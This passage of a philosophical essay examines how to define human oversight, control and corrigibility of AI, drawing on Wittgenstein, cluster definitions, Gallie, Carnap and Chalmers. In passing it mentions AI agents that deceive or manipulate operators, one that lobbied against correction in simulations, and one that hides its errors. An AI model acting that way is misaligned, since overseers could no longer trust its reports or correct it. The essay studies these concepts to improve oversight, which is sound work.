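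The most useful test cases would be those where the signs of corrigibility conflict. For example, an agent might be able to repair a broken off switch only by disobeying an order not to touch the hardware. A list of requirements without priorities doesn't determine what the agent should do, while in Nayebi's list the order of the requirements decides it. Harms's account predicts that the agent would leave the hardware alone and tell its principal that the switch was broken, so that she could decide what to do. If agents trained on simpler examples reliably reported the problem and let the principal decide in conflicts they had never seen, it would be hard to explain their behavior as the result of a mixture of separate aims.

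## Typical features: family resemblance and cluster definitions

A definition could list typical features and require enough of them, instead of listing requirements that every case must meet or naming a single disposition. This may suit "corrigible" and "oversight", because the things people call by each name may resemble one another in many overlapping ways but have no feature that all of them share, either on the surface or underneath. The idea of this kind of resemblance goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who illustrated it with games.

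### Wittgenstein on games

In sections 65 to 71 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein answers an imagined critic who complains that he never says what all language has in common. He replies that there may be no such thing, and turns to games as an easier example. His advice, "don't think, but look!", is to check whether all games share a feature rather than assume, as most people do, that they must because they share a name.

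Wittgenstein starts with board games and moves on to card games and ball games. At each step some similarities disappear and others appear. Many games have winners and losers, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it is not competing with anyone. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing, but it has little else in common with chess. He calls these overlapping similarities "family resemblances". Shawver gives an example in her commentary, *Aphorism 65-69 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*. Al has the same eyebrows as Jack and the same smile as Bob, and Bob has the same ears as Elmer, but no feature is common to all four. Wittgenstein also compares a concept to a thread, which is strong because many fibres overlap, even if no fibre runs the whole length.

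Wittgenstein argues that a word can be useful without clear boundaries. People don't know the boundaries of "game" because nobody has drawn any. Someone can draw one for a special purpose, but the word was usable before that, just as people could measure a field in paces before anyone fixed a pace at 75 centimetres. A game can also have rules without having a rule for everything. Tennis, for example, has no rule about how high to throw the ball. People teach the word by describing a few games and adding that "this and similar things" are games. According to Kuusela's *Wittgenstein and the unity of good*, Wittgenstein also holds that we can know what a game is without a definition, and that a blurred concept is still a concept.

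Wittgenstein shows that people can use a word well without being able to state a feature shared by everything it covers, so they shouldn't assume that there is one. He doesn't prove that games have nothing in common, because he looks at only several kinds and a more patient search might find a shared feature. Kuusela reads the wider discussion as advice about method. If attempts to define a word keep failing, it is worth checking whether the word has a family of uses before trying harder.

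Philosophers later began to speak of "family resemblance concepts", a habit that Sandis (2021), in *Family Games*, considers problematic. One danger is that the label conflates several ideas that Wittgenstein didn't put forward. He didn't give a list of the features of games or say how many of them an activity needs to count as a game.

### Prototypes, clusters and mechanisms

One of these later ideas is that some members of a category are better examples of it than others. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, asked 400 psychology students to list the attributes of everyday things, with a minute and a half for each. There were 120 things, 20 from each of six categories such as furniture, fruit and vehicles. In four categories only one attribute applied to all 20 members, and in the other two none did. Even a shared attribute could be uninformative, since "you eat it" is true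 of every fruit but also of bread.

Rosch and Mervis then scored each attribute from 1 to 20 by the number of members that had it, and added up the scores of each member's attributes. Members with high totals were usually the ones that other people had rated as the best examples, which psychologists call prototypes. A chair is a very good example of furniture and a telephone is a poor one.

However, a poor example can still be a full member, as a penguin is still a bird. Rosch and Mervis expected to find the pattern whether or not a category has features common to every member. So even if people regarded a pilot watching an autopilot as a better example of oversight than a compliance officer reading reports, oversight could still have a strict definition.

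Cluster definitions, by contrast, specify what belongs to a category. The philosopher Berys Gaut proposed ten properties that count towards something's being art, including beauty, the expression of emotion, intellectual challenge, skill, membership of an established art form and the intention to make art. According to *The Disjunctive Theory of Art* (Longworth and Scarantino, 2010), Gaut holds that anything with all ten is art, some smaller combinations are also enough, no single property is necessary, and anything with none isn't art. Ancient Egyptian art, for example, wasn't intellectually challenging and its makers didn't intend to make art, but it was beautiful, highly skilled and expressive. If no property is necessary, there are at least eleven ways to be art, because an object could have all ten properties or any nine. Gaut didn't specify how many properties are enough, and expected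 some combinations to be unclear cases. A threshold rule is a more rigid kind of cluster definition, which requires at least *m* of *n* listed features.

The philosopher Richard Boyd added that some features occur together because a causal mechanism keeps them together. Tigers share stripes, teeth and habits because they descend from the same ancestors and breed with one another, and a tiger born without stripes is still a tiger. Craver, in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, explains that philosophers often defend this view as a middle way between essences and mere conventions, but argues that convention still partly determines which mechanism defines a kind. Boyd's mechanism differs from the single disposition that Harms proposes for corrigibility because it can lie outside the individual and can produce only some of the features in any one case.

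A law could be such a mechanism for oversight. If it made employers appoint overseers, train them and give them authority, those features would tend to occur together. A survey of workplaces could show whether they do. But a cluster definition doesn't depend on the result, and a list of features can be useful even if only chance or history brought them together.

### Eight features of human oversight

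A brief search found no published account that applies family resemblance to human oversight, control or corrigibility, so the lists below are new. The closest work is *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), which applies the idea to measures of fairness, political neutrality and intelligence. It argues that each formal measure captures only part of such a concept, so evaluators should keep several measures even when they conflict.

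Eight features seem typical of human oversight: an assigned role, sight of the system's behaviour, the ability to recognise failure, the power to stop or change the outcome, time, authority, independence, and the intent to reduce harm. Independence here means that nobody pressures the overseer to let the system's decisions stand. The clerk and the engineer can be compared with a platform user whom Eslami describes as doing "everyday oversight". Suppose this user notices that a platform hides posts by people with certain names, and spends her evenings documenting it.

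| Feature | Clerk | Platform user | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned role | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sight of behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recognises failure | No | Yes | No |
| Power to stop or change | Yes | No | Yes |
| Time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Authority | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Intent to reduce harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 7 |

If oversight requires any five of the eight features, all three people are overseers. But the clerk and the platform user share only good intentions and sight of the system's behaviour.

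They couldn't share fewer than two and both pass. Two people with five features each have ten between them, counting repeats, but the list contains only eight different features, so at least two must appear twice. In general, if A and B are the sets of features that two cases have, and each case has at least *m* of the *n* features, then

|A ∩ B| = |A| + |B| − |A ∪ B| ≥ 2*m* − *n*.

If 2*m* − *n* is negative, the two cases may share nothing.

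Each feature is either present or absent, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible profiles. With a threshold of five, 56 + 28 + 8 + 1 = 93 of them pass, for profiles with exactly five, six, seven and eight features. The threshold makes a large difference:

| Features required | Profiles that pass | Fewest features that two passing cases share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 163 | 0 |
| 5 of 8 | 93 | 2 |
| 6 of 8 | 37 | 4 |

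A threshold of four features looks too low. An outsider who watches the system, recognises its failures, has plenty of time and is under no pressure would count as an overseer. So would an official who has the role, the authority, a stop button and good intentions, but no idea what the system is doing. They share none of the features that qualify them, and it is hard to see why a regulator would want one word for both.

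Even with a higher threshold, the cases need not all share a feature. If overseers must have at least six of eight features, any two share at least four. But each may lack two, so four overseers whose missing pairs don't overlap have no feature common to all of them. Shawver's Al, Jack, Bob and Elmer also have no feature common to all four, although they resemble one another much less closely. As long as the threshold is below eight, an overseer can lack any one feature and still qualify, so no feature is necessary.

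At a threshold of six of the eight features, the clerk fails and the engineer passes. This matches the common judgement that the engineer is better placed, but it makes him an overseer even though he can't tell when to intervene. Of the 93 profiles that pass at five of eight, 51 lack the ability to recognise failure or the power to do something about it, including seven that lack both. At six of eight, 15 of the 37 lack one or both. These are counts of possible combinations, so they don't measure how common the problem is in real workplaces. They suggest, though, that raising the threshold is a clumsy way to solve it. A threshold of eight would exclude the engineer, but also someone who does the job extremely well without an official appointment.

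### A required core with optional features

A mixed rule can treat some features as necessary and let the others compensate for one another. Suppose that oversight requires recognition of failure and the power to stop or change the outcome, plus any three of the other six features. Under this rule, 20 + 15 + 6 + 1 = 42 profiles pass. The engineer has seven features but fails because one of the required two is missing, while someone with only five passes if they include both. The clerk also fails because she can't recognise errors, as does the platform user, who can't stop anything.

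These two features belong in the core because, as Sterz and colleagues argue, an overseer who lacks either one will fail to prevent harm. The optional features can more easily make up for each other. A person with no formal appointment may oversee a system well if she has enough time, and a person with little time may cope if nobody punishes her for stopping the system when in doubt.

Gaut's own account has one necessary condition, that an artwork must be the product of an action. Helliwell (2024), in *AI and the Cluster Account of Art*, points out that this breaks his rule that no property is necessary. Gaut defended the condition as very thin, since chairs and pay freezes are also products of action. Helliwell keeps the cluster approach and concludes that pictures made by AI systems can count as art. Longworth and Scarantino allow some necessary conditions. On their view, a definition stops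 being a cluster definition only when all its conditions are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. The mixed rule for oversight therefore still counts as a cluster definition, although its necessary core is substantial.

However, counterexamples tend to add features to the required core. Sterz and colleagues' racist admissions overseer has seven of the eight features, including both required ones, and lacks only the intent to reduce harm. To exclude him, the rule would have to require intent as well, along with at least two of the remaining five features. Only 26 profiles would then qualify, and the core would look much like Sterz and colleagues' own four conditions.

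A passer-by who sees a delivery robot heading for a child and switches it off raises a different problem. She recognises the failure, can stop it, has enough time, means well and is under no pressure to let the robot carry on, so she counts as an overseer even under the stricter rule with 26 profiles. Making the assigned role necessary too, as Gaube and colleagues do, would exclude her. It seems reasonable to require only three features and accept the passer-by as a marginal case, but this is a decision about how to use the word, and more examples won't settle it.

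### Shorter lists for control and corrigibility

Control could be defined by a list of five features: people can choose and change their goals, reliably achieve them, command the AI system, stop it, and tell when something has gone wrong. Suppose that any three are enough. People whose food comes from AI systems that nobody can command may then qualify, because they choose what they want, reliably get it, and would notice if it stopped arriving. The staff of a laboratory with an experimental agent may also qualify, because they can command it, stop it and see its mistakes, even if it never achieves anything they want. The two groups share only the ability to tell when something has gone wrong, and one shared feature is the minimum when each group has three of the five. The definition would therefore include both the command of a machine, which the European Code of Practice emphasises, and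 the achievement of goals, which Chin and colleagues emphasise, without explaining why one word should cover both.

Here again, the ability to tell when something has gone wrong looks like a candidate for the core. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) makes a similar point about politics, drawing on the philosopher Philip Pettit. People can control a government by contesting its actions, but only if they can tell when it is interfering in their lives arbitrarily. If an AI system's decisions were too complicated for anyone to judge, everyone would be in the engineer's position.

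Even short descriptions of corrigibility combine features that need not occur together. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026), for example, mentions both tolerating correction and assisting it, but an agent could tolerate correction without assisting it.

A list of features for corrigibility might include stopping promptly when told, accepting changes to its goals, reporting its own errors, not deceiving or manipulating its operators, and protecting their means of correcting it. Suppose one agent fails only to report its errors, and another fails only to stop promptly. Both would count as corrigible under a rule that requires any four of the five features, and they would share the other three.

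However, an agent with every feature except honesty would also qualify. Dishonesty is much worse than silence or delay, because operators couldn't rely on the agent's reports or be sure that it had really accepted their changes. Requiring honesty plus any three of the other four features excludes only that profile and leaves the other five. The silent agent would still qualify unless it was staying silent to hide its errors. A supporter of Harms would add that a single disposition explains why honesty matters so much to the other features, but the rule works whether or not that is true.

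### Night watchmen and fortune-tellers

If similarity to a clear case were enough to make something art, everything would be art, because any two things resemble each other in some way. Longworth and Scarantino quote Noël Carroll's example of an alien carburettor, which resembles Rodin's *Gates of Hell* at least in being a material object. Mandelbaum (1965), in *Family Resemblances and Generalization concerning the Arts*, and Robert Richman before him raised the same problem about general words. Family resemblance may explain why people extend a word to new cases, but it doesn't explain why they don't extend it to everything.

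A definite list of features does provide a stopping point, as Longworth and Scarantino reply in defence of cluster definitions of art, but the features have to be specific. A night watchman at a data centre has an assigned role, authority, time, independence and a wish to prevent harm, which are five of the eight features, even if he has never heard of the AI system running there. He qualifies as an overseer only because the features don't mention the system. If they did, he would fail, because he has no role in overseeing it and no authority over it. An organisation could easily exploit this loose wording to exaggerate its oversight.

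Mandelbaum's more interesting objection is that Wittgenstein looked only at features that a rule book would describe, and missed relations such as purpose and origin. Someone telling fortunes with cards isn't playing a game, however much his movements resemble solitaire. Nor is an angry fight between two boys a game, although it may look very like a wrestling match. Mandelbaum also turns the family metaphor against Wittgenstein, since members of a family do have something in common, their ancestry, although nobody can see it in a photograph.

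The same thing happens with oversight. Two people sit at identical screens approving or rejecting benefit decisions, but one is deciding real claims and the other is a trainee practising on last year's cases. A video of them wouldn't show which one was exercising oversight.

This is a good objection to a list of visible features, but not to cluster definitions in general. Assignment, authority and intent are already relations between a person and other people, or between a person and a system. Mandelbaum claims only that people should look for a hidden shared feature of games in the right place, not that there must be one. His point helped revive the search for strict definitions of art, a turn that Kaufman (2007) opposes in *Family Resemblances, Relationalism, and the Meaning of ‘Art’*. Longworth and Scarantino add that attempts to define art by relations haven't produced a satisfactory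 strict definition either.

For oversight, at least, every case may well involve a role or activity whose purpose is to reduce harm from the system, even if the person doing it is careless or malicious. But this would be a thin condition, like Gaut's, because the clerk's office could meet it with a sentence in a job description.

### Whether there was a definition all along

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits claimed to have found the feature common to all games that Wittgenstein said he couldn't see. Playing a game, he wrote, is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In *Games and the Good*, Hurka and Tasioulas break this into three conditions. The player has a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient way to reach it, such as carrying the ball there by hand.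 And the player accepts those rules because they make the activity possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine also uses an inefficient method, but he isn't playing, because he would gladly switch.

The third condition is the kind of hidden feature that Mandelbaum had in mind. It is less clear whether Suits's definition covers every game. To make ring-a-ring-a-roses fit, one could say that the children are trying to fall over and that the rules make them dance and sing first, but that sounds made up to save the theory. *A critique of Suits’s (alleged) counterexample to Wittgenstein’s position* argues that Suits failed to find a feature common to all games, and that Wittgenstein objected only to the assumption that every definition must state an essence, not to definitions themselves. Suits's defenders concede part of this. An article in the New Statesman (2019)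 admits that his analysis doesn't exactly fit the English word, and Hurka and Tasioulas say that a few counterexamples wouldn't matter much if the analysis picks out something unified, interesting and close to what people mean.

That brings Suits closer to Wittgenstein than either side usually admits, since Wittgenstein allowed people to draw a boundary around a concept for a special purpose. Similarly, "oversight" could cover a loose family of activities, while a strict definition picks out the ones that reliably protect people.

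Suits's example also suggests that people can give up on strict definitions too early. *clusters without cluster concepts* (2022) describes how philosophers tried to define knowledge as justified true belief, found counterexamples, and kept adding conditions. Many people respond to this kind of difficulty by turning to a cluster definition, which the post argues was a mistake for art. Researchers have been trying to define human oversight of AI for much less time than philosophers have spent on knowledge or art, so their failure to agree so far is weak evidence that no strict definition exists.

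A logician might object that a threshold rule is already a strict definition. There are 56 ways to choose five features from eight, so one could write the five-of-eight rule as 56 combinations joined by "or", and meeting at least one of them would be both necessary and sufficient. The mixed rule would need only 20 combinations. Wittgenstein anticipated this objection. When his critic suggests that all games share the property of having at least one feature on a list, he answers that this is playing with words, like saying that what runs through the whole thread is the overlapping of its fibres.

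Longworth and Scarantino instead accept the long "or" statement as a definition. They say that every definition can state necessary and sufficient conditions in this trivial sense, and they call a definition classical only if each of its conditions is necessary. Their answer seems better than Wittgenstein's for a threshold rule, because such a rule is exact. But whether or not we call the 56-part statement a definition, it lets an overseer make up for a missing feature with another one, which she couldn't do if all eight were necessary.

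### Who chooses the features and weights

Aaron Meskin found a serious flaw in Gaut's original wording. If we add "made on a Thursday" to the ten properties, all eleven together are still sufficient for art, some smaller combinations are still sufficient, and no property is necessary, so being made on a Thursday counts towards being art. Longworth and Scarantino fix this by requiring each property to belong to at least one sufficient combination that would no longer be sufficient without it.

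People have to apply this test to their judgements about cases, not to the rule. Suppose someone added "appointed on a Thursday" to the eight features and kept the threshold at five. A person with four genuine features would then count as an overseer if appointed on a Thursday, so the day would be relevant under the rule. The test is whether people would accept that result, and independence is more likely to pass. Imagine two people who approve benefit decisions with the same training, time and powers, but one loses pay for every rejection. Most people would consider the difference relevant, and in a borderline case it could decide whether someone counts as an overseer.

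The features also need weights. Rosch and Mervis weighted attributes by how common they were, and checked their results with a second measure that used logarithms to make very common attributes count for less. Weighting by frequency works well for predicting what people find typical, but it would be a bad way to judge oversight. Suppose that 19 of 20 organisations assign somebody to watch their AI system, but only six employ anyone who can recognise its failures. Assignment would then add 19 points and recognition only six, so the clerk would look like a good example of an overseer because so many other people were in her position.

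Splitting a feature also changes its weight, even if no one states the change. If a company divided "authority" into a written mandate and the support of senior management, an overseer with both would gain a point. The eight features overlap in other ways too. For example, a person with ten seconds per decision is less likely to recognise a failure.

The engineer has every feature that the clerk has, plus time and independence, so he scores at least as high as she does under any weights that aren't negative. The ranking of the clerk and the platform user, however, depends on the weights. They tie at five points each if every feature counts once. The platform user leads six to five if recognising failure counts double, and the clerk leads six to five if the power to stop the system counts double. The list of features alone doesn't determine which of them ranks higher, so whoever sets the weights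 has to explain what the overseer is there to prevent.

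## Permanent dispute or a definition for each purpose

People who list the features of an overseer must also decide how much each one counts, and reasonable people disagree about that. Some philosophers conclude that there is no single correct definition. On one view, disputes over certain words never end but are still worth having. On another, people should write a definition for each purpose and judge it by how well it serves that purpose.

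### Gallie's champions

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, imagines a sport like skittles in which nobody keeps score. One team relies on speed, another on direction, others on swerve or spin. There are no judges, and the title of "the champions" can change hands on any day. Each team's supporters call their own team the champions and try to convert the rest. They all use the word to mean the team that plays best, but they disagree about what counts as playing best, and no general rule can settle the disagreement.

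Gallie thought that art, democracy, social justice and "a Christian life" work roughly like this. He called such concepts essentially contested and gave seven conditions for them:

1. The word credits something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can reasonably rank the parts in different orders of importance.
4. The achievement can change with circumstances in ways that nobody can predict.
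5. Each side knows that others dispute its use, has some grasp of their criteria, and uses the word both to attack and to defend.
6. All sides trace their use to an original exemplar whose authority they accept.
7. It is plausible that their competition sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement as well as possible.

The first five conditions define this kind of concept. The last two distinguish it from a confused one, because without a shared exemplar the fast bowlers and the straight bowlers might be playing different games.

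Gallie's theory leaves a lot of room for strength in one feature of a concept to make up for weakness in another. In his example of a sport, a team can make up for poor direction with great speed, although every team has to give each factor some weight, however slight. He goes further with democracy, where he lets strength in two features make up for the absence of a third. He thinks many people in the West are confused when they treat the power to choose and remove governments as an absolute requirement, because a society with equal access to office and active participation at every level might have a responsive government without competitive elections. This is hard to accept, since people who can't remove their government depend on its staying responsive.

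### Whether the three terms qualify

| Condition | Human oversight | Control | Corrigibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valued achievement | Yes, if it means effective oversight | Only in phrases such as "meaningful human control" | Usually, but not by definition |
| Several parts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rival rankings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open to change | Yes | Yes | Less so once someone states it formally |
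| Used against rival uses | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, but authors often coin new names |
| Agreed exemplar | Loosely | For command of a machine, but perhaps not for wider senses | An agreed source, but no agreed example |
| Useful competition | Plausible | Plausible for "meaningful human control" | Yes, but much of it works by proof and counterexample |

The term "human oversight" can be neutral, since a bank's oversight of its traders can be poor, but "effective human oversight" is clearly praise, and people differ on how much each of its parts matters. Gaube and colleagues emphasise reducing harm. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) treats being in the loop, on the loop or in command as only partial expressions of oversight, and adds people's awareness of how their own choices and data shape the systems they use.

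"Control" alone fails the first condition, because saying that a slave owner has control doesn't credit him with anything worthwhile. "Meaningful human control" is different, because campaigners used the phrase for something they thought worth protecting.

Corrigibility is harder to classify as a term of praise. Safety researchers mostly use the word that way, but Nayebi proved that a corrigible agent can still do harm. Someone who feared that a dictator would get hold of an obedient AI system could correctly call that system corrigible and mean it as a criticism.

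Gallie accepts loose exemplars, such as a long and vague tradition of revolts and reforms for democracy, and a set of separate traditions for art. By that standard, human oversight could descend from the old practice of having one person check another's work. Meaningful human control could descend from the ordinary case of a person steering a vehicle by hand, and its theories are attempts to keep what was good about that case when a machine steers. The argument over whether a car should follow its driver's plans or the reasons she really has looks much like one between Gallie's teams.

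Gallie says it is always fair to ask whether the two sides of a dispute have the same achievement in mind. In the wider dispute about control, they probably don't. Chin and colleagues define control by people's goals, while the European Code of Practice is about directing and shutting down a model. People could have either kind of control without the other, so using a separate word for each would end most of the dispute.

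Corrigibility has a clearer origin than the other two terms, since later researchers keep returning to the 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues. But that paper lists what a corrigible agent would do, and the field has no actual agent that everyone accepts as a model. Also, not all researchers fight over the word, unlike the supporters in Gallie's sport, who would never agree to call their team anything but the champions. Carey and Everitt called their version "shutdown instructability", and Thorstad says openly which of Thornley's conditions he drops.

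Researchers can also lose an argument about corrigibility. Gallie contrasts essentially contested concepts with scientific theories, most of which eventually suffer "a definite or judicial knock-out". When Holtman found that his corrected agent still lobbied in some simulations, he conceded that it was less corrigible than people would like, and others could see the problem without sharing his values. Corrigibility therefore seems a poor example of an essentially contested concept. People will go on disagreeing about how obedient an AI system should be, but they can still agree on what "corrigible" means.

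### What a permanent argument is good for

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron complained in 2002 that lawyers had begun to use Gallie's phrase "essentially contested" for anything people argue about fiercely. "Essentially" is supposed to mean that the argument is about the core of the concept and not just its borderline cases. Waldron's example was the rule of law, which both sides invoked in the dispute over Florida's votes in the 2000 US presidential election.

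Waldron explains how such a dispute can be productive by appealing less to an exemplar than to a shared problem, which is how to make the law rule instead of whoever is in power. Some people think this mainly requires clear rules laid down in advance, while others put more weight on fair procedures and institutions. Each view is a proposed solution to a problem that nobody quite knows how to solve, and people who have to defend their solution against the others come to understand the problem better.

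This fits human oversight rather well. The shared problem is how to protect people from decisions that machines make in huge numbers while keeping people responsible for them. One solution is to have a person approve every decision, another is to have a person watch who can step in, and a third is to write an agenda in advance. Defenders of approval have to explain how the approver will notice errors, and defenders of watching have to explain how the watcher will stay alert. Baum and Laux, who favour watching, admit that it requires sustained vigilance without the engagement of taking part.

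Gallie doesn't claim that every such argument is worthwhile. He would judge the contest in his sport differently if the supporters ruined themselves or split into hostile political camps, and he isn't sure that the contest over "democracy" does more good than harm. Arguing about oversight also harms people, mostly those who aren't taking part in the argument. If the clerk wrongly refuses someone a benefit, that person can't wait for the theorists to deepen their understanding, so the clerk's office needs a fixed rule even if the wider argument continues.

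The argument may also last for worse reasons. *Tulkintoja olennaisesti kiistellyistä käsitteistä*, a Finnish survey of interpretations of Gallie, distinguishes readings that trace dispute to the concept itself from those that trace it to social processes, history or politics. If companies keep arguing about "oversight" because a vague word is cheaper to comply with, the dispute could last a very long time without being essential to the concept.

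### The charge of relativism

If there is no principle for choosing between rival uses, the clerk's managers may seem entitled to theirs. They could say that they rank speed above recognizing errors.

Gallie expected critics to call his paper a betrayal of reason. He replies that an argument can have force even if it will never convince everybody. In his example, a wavering supporter of one team sees a rival team play brilliantly, realises more fully what he had always valued in the exemplar, and changes sides. The other supporters of his old team stay loyal, but they notice that it now has to do better. Gallie thinks the waverer's change of mind can be rational, and not merely something for psychologists to explain.

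Evidence about oversight can work in the same way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which an algorithmic risk score didn't make people's pretrial decisions more accurate, and in some conditions widened the racial disparity, because people anchored on the number. An official who favoured human approval because he expected approvers to catch errors now has a good reason to change his mind. One who favours it because she thinks a person ought to make each decision can keep her view, but she has to explain how the decision remains the person's own.

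Another reply distinguishes a shared concept from rival conceptions of it. H. L. A. Hart, John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin all used some form of this distinction. In Dworkin's example, a father tells his children not to treat people unfairly. He has examples of unfair acts in mind, but he wants the children to follow the concept of fairness rather than his examples. If one of them convinced him that one of those acts was fair, he would admit his mistake. His theory of what makes acts unfair is a conception of fairness, and it can be wrong.

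In the same way, monitoring an AI system and intervening when needed to reduce harm could be the shared concept of human oversight, and the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues could be one conception of it. The clerk's managers can then be mistaken in claiming human oversight, because they can't show that someone with ten seconds and no ability to recognise errors can monitor the system and intervene when needed.

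This answers the charge only when the shared concept is specific enough to rule something out. The two kinds of control share little beyond the idea that people get things to go the way they want, which rules out almost nothing.

### Definitions made for a job

Rudolf Carnap took a more practical view of words. In 1950 he described explication, which replaces a vague concept with a more exact one, and one of his examples was "fish". People once used the word for almost anything that lived in the sea, including whales. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one that excludes whales. Carnap called the new concept *piscis* to distinguish it from the old one. Zoologists adopted it because it supported more general truths about animals, not because they had discovered that people misunderstood their own word.

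Carnap named four criteria for a good explication. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases, though it may differ considerably. It should be exact. It should be fruitful, which for Carnap meant that people can use it to state many laws or theorems. And it should be as simple as the other three criteria permit.

Carey and Everitt's definition of shutdown instructability does very well on Carnap's criteria of exactness and fruitfulness, because it yields a theorem. It does less well on similarity to corrigibility, because some manipulative agents satisfy it. Carnap doesn't say how to weigh the criteria against each other, so it is again unclear whether the definition's strengths compensate for this weakness. Carey and Everitt avoided the question by giving their concept a new name instead of calling it corrigibility.

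Baum and Laux defend their definitions partly on the ground that people in different disciplines can understand them. Carnap's list doesn't include this criterion, but it is a sensible addition when lawyers, psychologists and engineers all have to use the word. Baum and Laux also take a more practical view of fruitfulness than Carnap, because they want definitions that people can build into systems and check. They add that they aren't explicating the AI Act's own terms.

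Sally Haslanger asked what we want the concepts of gender and race to be, given what we need them for. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask the same question about the field of AI safety. They also borrow her distinction between the concept people think they apply and the one they actually apply. Many researchers say AI safety is about preventing harm from AI, but in practice treat work on bias or privacy as marginal.

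Harding and Kirk-Giannini want a concept of AI safety that explains what the field's central research has in common and helps to reduce harm. They conclude that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. They say that a concept too far from normal usage would risk changing the subject, but they accept some surprising results.

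To support the second job, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. One ranks projects purely by how much harm it expects them to prevent, another considers only catastrophic harms from future systems, and the third considers only engineering methods. They argue that the first would prevent the most harm. This is nearly true by construction, because the first community picks whatever it expects to prevent the most harm, while the others have to ignore some of the options. But real communities misjudge which projects are promising, and a narrow definition might protect unfashionable work from being crowded out by more popular projects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would keep its priority if it deserved it, but this assumes that people can judge whether it does.

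Their conclusion is itself a strict definition, although a forum post called *Conceptual Engineering* presents improving concepts as an alternative to looking for necessary and sufficient conditions. Asking what a word is for is a way to choose between kinds of definition, and sometimes it will favour a strict one over a cluster or a scale.

A tribunal deciding whom to blame needs a definition of human oversight that focuses on what each person knew and could have done. An office trying to catch wrong benefit decisions needs a different definition, and so does a researcher comparing two displays. A single definition is unlikely to serve all three well.

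### How far the method reaches

Himmelreich and Köhler (2022), in *Responsible AI Through Conceptual Engineering*, apply the method to the question of who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. They argue that the dispute is partly about the content of "responsibility" and related concepts, and that people should choose between the options by asking why responsibility matters. For example, if holding people responsible serves partly to give developers a reason to take care, that could favour a less demanding condition of control than if it serves only to settle who deserves punishment. They aim to show how to approach the dispute rather than settle it. Veluwenkamp (2025) poses a question like Haslanger's in the title *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*.

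*Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology* (Hopster and Löhr, 2023) argues that people often redesign concepts to adapt them to new technology rather than to fix a defect. Anticipatory oversight is an example, since defining oversight as watching each step worked well for machines that took few steps.

In *The distinction between generic and specific concepts*, van de Poel argues that people can design specific concepts but that designing generic ones is problematic, partly because a generic concept has no well-defined function to design for. By that standard, corrigibility is the best candidate for redesign of the three terms, since researchers introduced it for a particular problem. Oversight comes next, and control is the worst candidate because people use the word in many unrelated contexts, such as bladder control and border control.

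Baum and Laux recommend one definition of a human overseer, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend one definition of AI safety. The method also allows several definitions of the same term for different purposes, but neither pair proposes this.

### Dropping the word

Before anyone writes a new definition, it helps to know whether people disagree about anything except the word. In an example from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them, and people argue about whether he goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing behind it. Once people separate these two senses, they have nothing left to argue about.

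A dispute of this kind is merely verbal. Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that this diagnosis seems to imply that people should declare the dispute over, so it is important to get it right. Chalmers offers a test in *Verbal Disputes*. The two sides stop using the disputed word and its obvious synonyms, then look for a sentence that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. As a rough guide, a sentence is part of the dispute if settling it would lead reasonable people to settle the original question too. If the two sides find such a sentence, the dispute was at least partly real; otherwise, it was probably verbal.

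The test would not work in a language where "good" was the only moral word, because banning that word would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement.

Baum and Laux deny that the clerk is an overseer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* counts a person who approves each decision as one of three models of human oversight, so it would seem to include her, if only as a bad example. Chalmers suggests giving each sense of a term its own subscript. If "oversight₁" means having to approve each decision before it takes effect, and "oversight₂" means meeting Baum and Laux's conditions for an overseer, then the clerk has oversight₁ but not oversight₂.

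Both sides can accept that. Without using the word, they can also agree that no decision takes effect until she approves it and that her approval does little to protect claimants, so their dispute so far is about what the word means. Both cite Green and Chen's experiment as a reason to ask more of the human than being present.

But two other disagreements could remain, one of them factual. Suppose an office can afford three trained officials. They could approve every decision, or they could let the system run, watch it and stop it when necessary. Baum and Laux think the second arrangement, if run well, may protect people better than a formal approval step. Someone could reply that people pay more attention when nothing happens without their approval. The office could try both and count the wrong decisions that take effect under each.

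The other disagreement is about values. Some people think a human should make every decision to deny someone the money they live on, even if this catches no additional errors, while others care only about the errors. Counting wrong decisions won't settle this disagreement, so Gallie may be right that it has no end. Chalmers's method doesn't refute him, but it shows that the permanent part of the dispute is much smaller than it seemed.

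Chalmers also points out that people can agree only in words. A company, a trade union and a regulator might all sign a statement that high-risk AI needs effective human oversight, but only because each means something different by "oversight". They could find out by trying to rewrite the statement without that word.

People cannot always drop a disputed word, however. Chalmers notes that what counts as "murder" or "marriage" seriously affects people's lives, and that words such as "torture" carry a judgement that remains even after their senses are distinguished. "Human oversight" carries approval, so people have a reason to apply the term to their own arrangements.

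### Credit under an easier sense

That reason underlies the main objection to having a definition for each purpose. Suppose a researcher compares the engineer's display with another and reports the engineer's average of 0.83 across the six features. The average is harmless in the paper, but the supplier then tells a hospital that its product scores 83 per cent for human oversight. The hospital needs somebody to notice when the system fails, which is the one thing the engineer can't do.

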